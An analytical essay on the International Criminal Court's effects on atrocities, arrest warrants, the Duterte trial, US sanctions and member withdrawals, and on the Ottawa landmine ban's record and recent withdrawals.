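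The results for rebels are much weaker. Jo and Simmons first estimated that an increase in the court's activity would spare about 17 of every 100 civilians a rebel group would otherwise have killed. Michael Broache, a political scientist at the University of Tampa, then found duplicate observations in the rebel data. In a correction under the same title, Jo and Simmons (2017) reported that the deterrent effect on rebels was only marginally significant, and the new estimate is about 11 in 100. They also found that ratification was associated with about 70 percent more killing by rebels in the corrected data. They had previously found no effect. The findings for governments did not change.

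Rebel groups in the sample killed an average of 83 civilians in each year they were active, while governments killed an average of 34 a year, excluding the Rwandan genocide. If joining the court provokes rebels to kill more civilians, those deaths offset some of the lives saved when governments kill fewer. But nobody has shown that joining has this effect, and governments that expect trouble from rebels may simply be more likely to join.

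### Does the court prolong wars?

A leader who expects a trial after the war has a reason to keep fighting. Prorok tested this in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017), using data on every pairing of a government and a rebel group in civil conflicts from 2002 to 2013. She found that active involvement by the court made a conflict significantly less likely to end when the leaders faced little threat of punishment at home. The court added less to the risks of leaders who already faced prison or death at home if they lost.

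Here selection biases the comparison against the court, because prosecutors go where the violence is worst, and those wars might have lasted longer anyway. Prorok reports that her result holds after she corrects for this, but it depends on a small number of wars because the court had investigated only eight countries by 2013.

Jo and Simmons complain that some critics call the court too weak to deter anyone and yet frightening enough to keep wars going. That is a fair criticism of anyone who makes both claims, but the two sets of results can both be true, because a government could order fewer massacres and also refuse to negotiate. The results also concern different events. Simmons and Danner link ratification, which usually comes before or after a crisis, to tentative steps towards peace in countries with weak institutions, while Prorok studies what happens when prosecutors arrive in the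 middle of a war.

### Where wanted leaders can go

The statistics provide very little evidence about leaders like Vladimir Putin, whose country never joined the court and who faces no prospect of arrest at home. The most visible effect of a warrant on such leaders is to limit their travel.

South Africa, a member of the court, was due to host Putin in August 2023 at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging powers. The main opposition party asked a South African court to order his arrest. President Cyril Ramaphosa replied in court papers that arresting Putin would amount to a declaration of war on Russia. In July the two governments agreed that Putin would stay away, and he addressed the summit by video while his foreign minister attended in person.

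The al-Bashir case had made the risk credible. In June 2015 he attended a summit in Johannesburg, and a judge ordered the government not to let him leave while the court considered an application for his arrest. He flew home from a military air base. The following year South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal ruled that the government had broken the law by failing to arrest him. So by 2023 Ramaphosa had to consider South Africa's own courts as well as a possible reprimand from The Hague.

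Mongolia faced no comparable pressure at home when it welcomed Putin with a guard of honour in September 2024. It lies between Russia and China and buys most of its fuel from Russia. The judges found that it had broken its obligations, but it received no penalty. According to Human Rights Watch, Tajikistan has also received him twice without arresting him. It gave notice in November 2026 that it would leave the court.

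Putin has missed other meetings in member states, including the 2024 G20 summit and the 2025 BRICS summit, both in Brazil. But he has visited countries outside the treaty, including China, India and the United States, where he went to Alaska in August 2025.

Benjamin Netanyahu's experience has been similar. He has travelled repeatedly to the United States, and in April 2025 he visited Hungary, which was then a member. Viktor Orbán's government had promised not to arrest him, and announced on the day he arrived that it would leave the court. Poland promised him safe passage to the commemoration at Auschwitz in January 2025, though he did not go. In September 2025 his aircraft took a longer route to New York that avoided French airspace. Many reports attributed the detour to the warrant, but a French official said that France had given permission for the flight.

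Al-Bashir lived with such restrictions for ten years after his first warrant in 2009, though members including Chad, Kenya and Uganda let him visit. Malawi refused to receive him for an African Union summit in 2012, and the organisation moved the meeting to Ethiopia. In 2013 he left Nigeria early, after activists asked a court there to order his arrest. These incidents were embarrassing but did not stop the war in Darfur.

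A warrant may matter more after a leader loses power. Jo and Simmons cite a theoretical model by Gilligan in which the court deters some abuses by leaving a deposed ruler fewer countries to flee to. But a ruler with nowhere safe to go might also hold on to power more tightly, much as Prorok's results suggest.

### Rodrigo Duterte

Duterte became president of the Philippines in 2016 after promising to kill drug dealers. Police acknowledged 6,252 deaths in the campaign that followed, and prosecutors at the court put the total as high as 30,000. In February 2018 the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation. Duterte gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the Philippines left the court on 17 March 2019.

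The Philippines' withdrawal from the court did not protect Rodrigo Duterte from charges over earlier events. Under Article 127, as Simmons and Danner note, a state that withdraws keeps the duties to cooperate that it took on as a member. Under the same article, withdrawal does not affect any matter the court was already considering. The charges cover November 2011 to March 2019, when the Philippines was a member.

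The legal argument was close. Judges did not authorise a full investigation until September 2021, two and a half years after the Philippines had left, whereas they had authorised the Burundi investigation two days before that country's withdrawal took effect. The Philippine government argued that a preliminary examination was too informal to keep a case alive, and in 2023 two of the five appeals judges agreed. The other three, for procedural reasons, did not decide the point. When Duterte's lawyers raised it again, pre-trial judges ruled in October 2025 that the examination did count as a matter under consideration. The opposite ruling would have let governments give notice as soon as the prosecutor showed an interest, and escape investigation if judges took more than a year to authorise one.

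Even with jurisdiction, the court needed the Philippine government's cooperation to bring Duterte to The Hague. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., won the 2022 election in alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara, who became vice-president. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *V Haagu začal proces s filipínským exprezidentem Dutertem*, the Philippines refused to work with the court's investigators until 2024. The alliance broke down the same year. Sara Duterte left the cabinet in June, and in November she said publicly that she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if she were murdered. The lower house of congress impeached her in February 2025.

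Judges in The Hague issued a confidential warrant for former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte on 7 March 2025, and the Philippine authorities carried it out four days later, according to *Duterte trial opens in The Hague*. Police detained him at Manila's airport when he returned from Hong Kong and put him on a flight to the Netherlands that night. The government said it was acting on a request from Interpol, the international police organisation. A 2009 Philippine law allows the authorities to surrender suspects to an international court.

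Domestic politics probably explains most of this. The treaty and Duterte's alleged crimes were the same in 2025 as in 2022, but his family's relationship with the president had changed. The government's press officer, Claire Castro, gave a different account, saying that the case began with complaints from Filipinos about the killings, according to HeadTopics' *Rodrigo Duterte ICC Trial Begins Nov 30 in The Hague* (2026). The case did begin that way, and the victims' families had pursued it for years at some risk, but that doesn't explain why Marcos stopped resisting. He could not have handed Duterte over earlier, though, because there was no warrant.

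The court still made a difference that Philippine politics alone could not have made. Duterte had appointed most of the country's Supreme Court and remained popular, so a trial at home would have been slow and might never have happened. The warrant gave Marcos a way to remove a rival in a single day, on charges that foreign prosecutors had already prepared.

Duterte, 81, pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity when his trial opened on 30 November 2026. According to *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte pleads not guilty to alleged crimes against humanity* (2026), the charges cover more than 80 alleged murders, some from his years as mayor of Davao City and the rest from his presidency. Prosecutors say he created, funded and armed death squads. His lawyers say that there was no state-wide policy of killing and that he is not responsible for murders by police and armed groups.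 They also argued that his mental decline made him unfit for trial, but the judges rejected this in October after a medical examination. A verdict is unlikely before 2028.

He is only the second former national leader to appear before the court over crimes allegedly committed in power. The first was Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire, whom the judges acquitted in 2019. Gbagbo had refused to accept defeat in an election, and he too reached The Hague because a rival had replaced him. Neither country was a member when it surrendered its former leader, although Côte d'Ivoire had accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration.

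### Members, weaker outsiders and major powers

The best evidence of restraint comes from member states, and much of that restraint works through national law. The court never opened a full investigation in Colombia, but its prosecutor monitored the country for 17 years, until Colombia had its own tribunal for crimes committed in its civil war. Jo and Simmons cite reports that fear of the court helped persuade the paramilitary leader Vicente Castaño to demobilise. How many lives such pressure has saved across all member states is uncertain, for the reasons given above, but the results for governments would be hard to explain if it had no effect.

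In weaker states outside the treaty, the court's effect depends on who is in power. A warrant against a leader can go unused for years and then become useful to whoever overthrows him. Jo and Simmons concede that the court had done little to restrain violence in Sudan or Libya. Sudan's transitional cabinet agreed in 2021 to hand over al-Bashir, but the army seized power that October and he has never appeared in The Hague.

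No American, Chinese or Russian official has stood trial at the court. In 2021 the prosecutor, citing limited resources, set aside alleged crimes by American forces in Afghanistan to concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State. The court's warrant for Putin has kept him away from some summits, but Russia has continued the war. By late 2025 Ukraine had recovered fewer than 2,000 of the more than 19,000 children it says Russia deported. Qatar and others mediated some of those returns, and it is hard to tell whether the warrant helped.

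A major power that joins the court keeps considerable protection for its nationals if its own courts work. In 2020 the prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes in Iraq, but she closed the examination because she could not conclude that Britain had shielded them from justice.

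## The United States campaign against the court, and the members that left

The United States has tried since 2002 to keep its citizens beyond the court's reach. At first it pressed each member state to promise never to hand over an American. Since 2020 it has also punished the court's officials, and in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the court as a whole.

### Aid cuts and non-surrender agreements

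President George W. Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act in August 2002, a month after the Rome Statute took effect. The act forbids most American cooperation with the court and lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free an American in its custody. Critics call it "The Hague Invasion Act" (Justice in Conflict, *It's all about control*, 2025). In practice, the provisions that cut off military aid to members of the court mattered more. They exempted NATO countries, some other allies and any state that signed an agreement not to surrender Americans to the court.

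These agreements relied on Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, which forbids the court to request a surrender that would make a state break an international agreement requiring another country's consent to the surrender. Many governments took this to mean agreements about troops stationed abroad, but the Bush administration wanted new agreements covering all American citizens. The EU replied in September 2002 that any member signing the American draft would violate its obligations to the court.

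In July 2003 the administration suspended military aid to 35 countries, including Brazil and South Africa. It announced its hundredth non-surrender agreement in May 2005, but fewer than half of the court's members had signed one. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups, counted 54 governments that had publicly refused to sign.

In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the American political scientist Judith Kelley asked why so many governments refused to sign. She compared those that signed with those that did not, taking account of their ties to the United States, their support for the court and their respect for the rule of law at home. Only members of the court had a commitment that signing could break, so if governments with a strong rule of law refused because they take commitments seriously, the rule of law should matter mainly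 among members. Kelley found that it did. Members with a strong rule of law were more likely to refuse, and so were governments that valued the court itself.

These refusals are better evidence than a high compliance rate, because the demand came from outside, after many of these states had already ratified. But they don't show that the states would arrest an American. A government could lose its military aid by refusing to sign a document about a hypothetical arrest, but it would lose far more by making a real one, and no member has had to do that.

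The policy also hurt the United States. In 2006 Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, said cutting military aid to partner countries was like "shooting ourselves in the foot". Congress ended that part of the act in January 2008, while some members were still refusing to sign.

### From two officials to the whole court

Relations improved under Barack Obama, who sent observers to the court's meetings. Justice in Conflict argues that both American parties have wanted to control the court, Republicans through coercion and Democrats by deciding how much evidence and cooperation to give it.

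In March 2020 the court's appeals judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could cover American forces. Donald Trump responded in June with an executive order allowing asset freezes and entry bans against court officials. Sixty-seven members issued a joint statement of support for the court, as JURIST's *ICC member countries issue joint response to US sanctions* (2020) reported. The administration still sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior colleague that September. Joe Biden revoked the order in April 2021.

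Trump signed a broader order, Executive Order 14203, on 6 February 2025. The law firm Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that it protects Americans and citizens of American allies, such as Israel, that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The first target was Karim Khan, then the prosecutor. By the end of November 2026, 13 current and former staff were under sanctions, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). They include the court's president, Tomoko Akane. The administration also sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups and a UN human rights expert.

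On 13 July 2026, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary". JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) points out that only the members can dissolve the court, so the plan was to pull members away. According to Africanews, a State Department official said that Washington would press governments to leave the court and stop funding it, and that countries relying on American help while accepting the court's authority could expect "increased scrutiny". The court was already in trouble, and eleven days after Rubio's announcement its members removed Khan from office for serious misconduct.

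On 9 October the State Department put the court itself on the sanctions list. The same day, the Treasury issued a licence that lets most dealings with the court continue for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. Under the licence, members can keep paying their contributions, and the court can pay salaries and rent. The State Department said the delay would give members time to make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, and that it might adjust the licence depending on how they did.

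### How American sanctions work in The Hague

The Netherlands, which hosts the court and is a member, has no duty to enforce American sanctions. But the court needs banking services, insurance, software and airline tickets, and many of the companies that sell these things are American or do business in the United States.

The sanctions bar American citizens and companies from dealing with the court. Steptoe notes that a subsidiary incorporated abroad does not count as an American company under the order, though rules against helping others evade the sanctions may still apply to it. Dollar payments are a problem even between two Europeans, because they usually pass through an American bank.

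The order also lets the State Department sanction any foreign person or company that gives material support to the court, even a Dutch bank that handles only euros. A sanctioned bank could lose its access to the American financial system, which is worth far more to it than the court's account. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) describes how fear of being sanctioned leads companies outside American jurisdiction to follow the sanctions anyway. A European bank may therefore drop the court on its lawyers' advice, without the United States ever punishing it.

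The United States has sanctioned individual judges at the court. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

Russia also retaliated, putting Khan and several judges on its wanted list in 2023. That made travel riskier for them but did little to stop the court's work, because the court does not rely on Russian banks or software.

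### Replacing banks and software

The court has spent months preparing. It has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, dropped a French insurer and paid employees some of their 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news agency AP and the website JusticeInfo. Japan, the largest contributor to its budget, paid its annual share early.

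The head of the court's Trust Fund for Victims told AP that a project to provide medical care to victims is already more than a year late because a partner organisation pulled out over the sanctions.

Banking may now be a more urgent problem than software. The Treasury issued separate licences for some telecommunications and business software, for pensions and for the care of detainees. None of the licences covers the judges and officials whom the United States has sanctioned by name. The licence for ordinary payments expires in April, and diplomats want the banking problem solved by mid-February.

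On 2 December, Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights called for the court to have an account at the European Central Bank (ECB), in Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026). As Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump* explains, Article 23 of the ECB's statute allows it to do banking business with international organisations. The United States would find it much harder to blacklist the euro area's central bank than a commercial bank, but the banks used by the court's employees and suppliers would still have to accept its payments. The two groups also want publicly owned European banks with little American business to serve sanctioned officials and human rights organisations.

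The EU also has a Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign sanctions laws. On the day of the October sanctions, Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, asked the EU to apply it to the court's case. The European Commission promised to protect the court and European businesses, and described the six-month delay as "room for dialogue", according to the Israeli news site Ynet. In late November, Human Rights Watch was still urging members to press the EU to activate the statute.

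Activating the EU's blocking statute would give banks a legal reason to keep the court as a client, but probably not a strong enough commercial one. The EU used the statute in 2018 against renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies such as Total still left the country. The court's case is easier in one respect, because it needs only a few banks and suppliers, and governments own or control some that could serve it.

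Others are fighting the sanctions in court. Human Rights Watch counted seven lawsuits in American federal courts, including its own and one by three of the sanctioned judges. In 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the sanctions order against two American human rights advocates, on free speech grounds. A similar ruling elsewhere could help Americans who work with the ICC without restoring the ICC's access to banking.

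States could also bring a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Opinio Juris' *US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2025) names the Netherlands and the sanctioned officials' home countries among the states with the most reason to do so. But the ICJ needs a basis for jurisdiction over the United States, which ended its general acceptance of ICJ jurisdiction in the 1980s.

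### The members that left

Only Burundi and the Philippines have completed a withdrawal. Burundi gave notice in October 2016, six months after the prosecutor began examining political killings there, and left a year later. Its government accused the court of concentrating on Africa. The Philippines left in 2019 under Rodrigo Duterte, after the prosecutor began examining his drug war. His government complained that others had politicised human rights. Both investigations continued after the withdrawals.

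Seven more countries have decided to leave the court: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Chad, Venezuela, Tajikistan and the Pacific island state of Naoero, formerly Nauru. All seven were still members at the start of December 2026 because none had completed the one-year notice period.

The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger declared in September 2025 that they were leaving at once and called the court an instrument of "neocolonial repression". The treaty does not allow an immediate exit, and Africanews reported that they began the formal procedure only in July 2026. The court's early investigations were all in Africa, which gives their complaint some basis, but African governments had asked for most of those investigations. The Australian legal scholar Mel O'Brien, in The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, attributes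 the withdrawals to the three countries' leaders wanting to avoid accountability for harming their own people. All three countries have also moved closer to Russia.

Chad is the clearest case of American influence. Its foreign minister said that an American official had asked Chad to reconsider its membership in a phone call on 23 July 2026. Four days after the call, Chad announced that it would leave.

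Venezuela followed in August. Its foreign minister said that others had used the court to deepen inequality between peoples and disregard their sovereignty. American forces had captured the former president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the government was taking part in talks that Washington supported, so American influence is plausible. But the government also had its own motive, because the court is investigating Venezuela's security forces and will continue to do so.

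Tajikistan gave notice of withdrawal on 20 November, the day after the American, Chinese and Russian leaders criticised the court at their summit in Shenzhen. Its parliament had already passed the necessary law in October, so the summit may not have prompted the decision. According to Infokava, diplomats say Washington and Moscow are both lobbying certain members hard to leave.

Some governments have reversed their decisions to leave. South Africa gave notice in 2016 but revoked it after a South African court ruled it unconstitutional, and the Gambia decided to stay after a change of president. Hungary is the most recent example. Viktor Orbán's government announced its withdrawal in 2025, to take effect in June 2026. Voters then elected a new government and parliament voted to stay, so Hungary remains a member.

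The seven departing states are about one in eighteen of the court's members, and none is a major funder, so the court can survive without their money. But once the withdrawals take effect, it can no longer use territorial jurisdiction to prosecute foreign soldiers for new crimes in countries such as Mali or Chad.

### Two claims to sovereignty

The American government argues that the court claims power over citizens of a country that never joined it. "America never joined the court," Rubio said in a 9 October video quoted in The Western Journal's *Marco Rubio Announces Aggressive Action Against 'Rogue' International Criminal Court* (2026). He warned that the court wanted to prosecute soldiers, border agents and elected leaders. The State Department says every American president since the treaty took effect has rejected the court's jurisdiction over Americans. The objection therefore predates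 Trump's presidency and has support in both parties, although the sanctions have divided them.

Washington has also extended its objection to the court's power over nationals of other countries that have not joined. Rubio said in July, in a government editorial published by VOA, the American state broadcaster, that the court's power over Americans "and those of other non-States Parties must end". This demand would cover Russians accused of crimes in Ukraine, whom the Biden administration had helped the court to investigate.

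Members answer that they have sovereignty too. On the delegation argument, a country such as Ukraine or Bangladesh has jurisdiction over crimes on its territory and may ask an international court to exercise it. Akane told the UN General Assembly in November that the sanctions struck at "the heart of the sovereign equality of states", Yeni Şafak reported. In October, the foreign ministers of Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands defended the court's independence but also promised constructive dialogue with states outside it. Members govern the court through the Assembly of States Parties. In the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, the Bureau, which is the Assembly's leadership committee, demanded that Washington revoke the measures immediately.

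The American view of jurisdiction, even if correct, doesn't by itself justify pressing Chad to leave or threatening a Dutch bank. Those measures interfere with which treaties other countries join and which customers their banks serve. Washington would presumably reply that it has no other court in which to contest the ICC's claim, since the ICC decides its own jurisdiction. It could still challenge individual cases there, or investigate its own soldiers and so oblige the court to step back. John Bellinger (2026), the State Department's legal adviser from 2005 to 2009, criticises the campaign in *The ICC Has Real Flaws*, objecting to dismantling the court without offering another way to prosecute genocide and war crimes.

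### What members might concede

The members' annual meeting opened in The Hague on 30 November 2026 and was due to run until 7 December. It was planned for New York, but the Bureau decided on 28 September to move it because of visa restrictions and the sanctions on court officials, as Libnanews reports. The agenda included the 2027 budget and the election of six judges. Members also had to decide who should lead any talks with the United States.

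The Dutch government wanted to spend the months before April looking for a diplomatic solution, while insisting that the court's independence was not negotiable, according to The Hague Insider's *ICC annual meeting in The Hague* (2026). It's hard to see what the Dutch could offer on those terms. The United States wants the court's powers to cover only the nationals of member states. American officials have also reportedly asked the court to drop its investigation of Israeli leaders and to exempt members of the Trump administration.

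One of the smaller concessions diplomats have discussed would exempt sitting heads of state and government of non-member countries. That would shield Putin while he stays in power, but it would not protect American soldiers. It might not protect Benjamin Netanyahu for long, because he was expected to leave office after losing his majority.

Another idea is to exempt troops on international missions. The Security Council tried a version of this in 2002, after the United States threatened to end the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia. It put off possible cases against peacekeepers from non-member states for twelve months and renewed the arrangement once. The United States gave up on a second renewal in 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib made it hard to win the votes. Such an exemption would not meet current American demands, which also cover politicians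 and Israelis.

Any of these changes that required amending the Rome Statute would come too late. JusticeInfo estimates that members could vote on an amendment in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the licence expires, and ratification would take longer. A quicker concession would have to come from the prosecutors or judges, perhaps as a narrower reading of immunity or a decision not to pursue certain cases. Members cannot order either without giving up the court's independence, which they say they are defending, but they could publish their own interpretation of the treaty and hope that the judges follow it.

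Opponents of concessions also doubt that they would work. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, predicts that appeasement would invite attacks on other international bodies. The court's experience partly supports her. In 2021 its prosecutor set aside the allegations against American forces in Afghanistan, yet the 2025 sanctions order still cited the court's investigations of American personnel. But the court had issued warrants against Israeli leaders in between, so this doesn't prove that Washington would ignore a larger concession.

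The Shenzhen declaration makes it harder to limit a compromise to the United States. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives its text, which says that the court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". The declaration includes no plan for acting on this, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply, according to IBTimes UK. But the three governments now share a position on consent and immunity, and a rule that protected all non-members' leaders would give Russia much of what it wants without requiring it to concede anything over Ukraine.

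On 3 December, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US sanctions* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had appealed to all 125 members to defend the court. He was still seeking a diplomatic solution but also urged them to prepare practical measures to keep the court running after April.

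## The landmine ban: a norm made without the major military powers

Unlike the International Criminal Court, the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa Convention, depends very little on states outside it. Its members give up antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near, and clear the ones already in the ground. The treaty has no court or standing inspectorate. States that haven't joined can do little to obstruct it, though they can easily ignore it.

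### A ban negotiated without a veto

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Governments first took up the problem under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed only on tighter restrictions, such as a requirement that antipersonnel mines contain enough metal for detectors to find them.

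Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, moved the talks elsewhere. At the end of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited governments to come back in fourteen months and sign a total ban. Only states that supported a ban took full part in the final negotiations in Oslo, where a two-thirds vote was enough to adopt a text.

At the Oslo conference, the United States made its support conditional on an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and an exemption for antipersonnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. Other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September 1997. The conference adopted the treaty the next day, and 122 states signed it in December. The treaty needed 40 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force, which it did on 1 March 1999. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan did not join.

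Members promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten, though other members can extend the deadline for clearance. The treaty allows no reservations. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

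### How the ban can affect armies outside it

The campaigners wanted to stigmatize the weapon, so that any government using it would lose standing at home and abroad, even if it had never signed the treaty. One sign of stigma is that governments feel they have to explain themselves. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that the 2024 resolution passed by 173 votes to 1, with 14 abstentions. Russia cast the only vote against. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. Such statements are easy to make, but a government that saw mines as ordinary weapons would have no need to make them.

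The ban also shrinks the legal market. Members cannot buy or sell antipersonnel mines, and 36 of the treaty's members in 2025 had once produced them. Singapore has never joined, but its only known producer, the government-linked Singapore Technologies Engineering, said in 2015 that it had left the business.

Allies can also influence a country that has not joined a treaty. Until the end of 2025, every NATO country except the United States belonged to the landmine treaty, so American commanders could not expect allied troops to help them lay antipersonnel mines.

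Domestic campaigners can press a government that diplomats cannot persuade, but they need evidence. Since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, which covers countries inside and outside the treaty. Its researchers rely on public information and have no right to inspect anything, but the campaign describes the report as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime".

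### Bower's case for going ahead

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, argues that the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court have both had substantial effects although the strongest military powers rejected them. He attributes this partly to new treaties building on older rules that outsiders already accept. The United States and China agree that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers, which a mine cannot do. They can refuse to join the ban, but they find the weapon awkward to defend and may end up promising restraint instead.

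Bower notes that critics have called such treaties utopian and counter-productive because they lack the states with the most money, troops and diplomatic weight. He responds by imagining what great-power support would have changed. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book quotes his conclusion that going ahead without the great powers "has not, on balance, been detrimental" to eliminating the mines. The events in Oslo support him, because American membership would have required an exception for Korea, and other governments with a dangerous border could have demanded the same.

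A more damaging criticism is that states gave up a weapon of little military value, which would make the treaty shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Campaigners helped to make this case. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Many governments with a tense border, including both Koreas, stayed out. India and Pakistan laid huge minefields along their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002.

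Finland is harder for the sceptics to explain, because its army had planned to use mines against an invasion. The country joined the ban only in 2012, then destroyed about a million mines. By 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces no longer considered mines a critical capability and said they had adapted to the restrictions. Finland appears to have given up a weapon it valued and found substitutes, roughly as campaigners had hoped armies would.

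### Stockpiles, trade and casualties

Members have mostly kept their promise to destroy their stockpiles. Ninety-four countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest *Landmine Monitor*. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks years after their deadlines. Some of the mines were old and would have needed replacing anyway, but without the treaty many armies would presumably have replaced them.

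More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines, and by 2025 as many as 40 had stopped. Four of the countries that stopped (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) were outside the treaty. The sceptics can easily explain this, because a government has little reason to keep making a weapon it does not need.

The collapse of the trade is harder to explain. Mines are cheap, and plenty of governments and armed groups were willing to buy them in the 1980s, but open exports almost disappeared in the mid-1990s. The United States adopted its export moratorium in October 1992, five years before the treaty, so the early change owes more to campaigners and sympathetic senators than to the ban. The treaty probably helped keep the market closed afterwards, although Iran has recently advertised antipersonnel mines for export.

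Government use of mines also became rarer. In the years just before 2022, the campaign's annual reports confirmed new use by only one government, Myanmar's, which has laid mines every year since the reports began. Armed groups continued to make their own mines.

Casualties are a less reliable measure. The campaign recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The total rose to 7,093 in 2020, fell to about 4,700 in 2022 and reached 6,929 in 2025, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*. These figures include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, and by improvised mines. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, but that was three times as many as in 2020.

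Two countries outside the treaty accounted for half of the 2025 casualty total. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The Syrian figure is weak evidence of whether governments are respecting the ban now, because old mines and munitions can kill long after a war. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents are still laying mines.

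### What American presidents did

The United States is not known to have used antipersonnel mines between the 1991 Gulf War and at least 2025, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Its formal policy changed often. Bill Clinton said in 1998 that the country would join the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces found alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004 but promised to give up mines that stay live indefinitely. Barack Obama ended production of antipersonnel mines in 2014 and ruled out using them anywhere except Korea.

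Donald Trump cancelled Obama's limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in June 2022. Biden used the treaty's wording in his policy, promising not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside Korea to do what the treaty forbids. But in November 2024, as Russian infantry advanced, he sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines. That broke his policy and appeared to end a 32-year moratorium on exports.

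Trump reversed the American limits again in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* cites researchers in the latest *Landmine Monitor* who say American aircraft may have scattered mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. Images show anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but the Gator system that drops them normally releases antipersonnel mines as well.

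The title of Bower's 2020 article on American policy, "Entrapping Gulliver", suits the years up to 2014. Each president until then accepted some limit on landmines, even though the United States could lawfully use them. None of them asked the Senate to consent to the treaty, so a later president could remove the limits without asking Congress. Russia, where campaigners had far less influence, had accepted fewer limits.

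### Russia's war and Ukraine's "suspension"

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, some made as recently as 2021. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls this the most widespread use in decades. The stigma against these mines did not restrain a government already under heavy sanctions for the invasion. The mines were also useful to Russia, whose minefields, a mix of antipersonnel and anti-tank mines, helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

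Ukraine, a member of the treaty, was still investigating in 2025 whether its forces had fired mines into the area around Izium in 2022. In June 2025 it announced that it would withdraw. Military analysts said leaving could help slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). But a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, so in July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was "suspending" the treaty until the war ended.

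Ukraine relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances. It argues that it joined the ban trusting the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The campaign has a strong objection to this argument, which is that the landmine treaty applies "under any circumstances", so its members accepted it knowing that someone might invade them. The campaign also claims that Article 73 rules out Ukraine's argument during a war. That seems overstated, since Article 73 only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties.

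Ukraine has since used newly assembled mines, including some dropped by drones. One Ukrainian group raised money on social media for 10,000 mines to be made with 3D printers. A ban that relies on closing factories and stopping exports is much harder to uphold when volunteers can make the weapon in a workshop.

### Why five members left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. No state had left before. All five border Russia and cited the threat from Russia as their reason.

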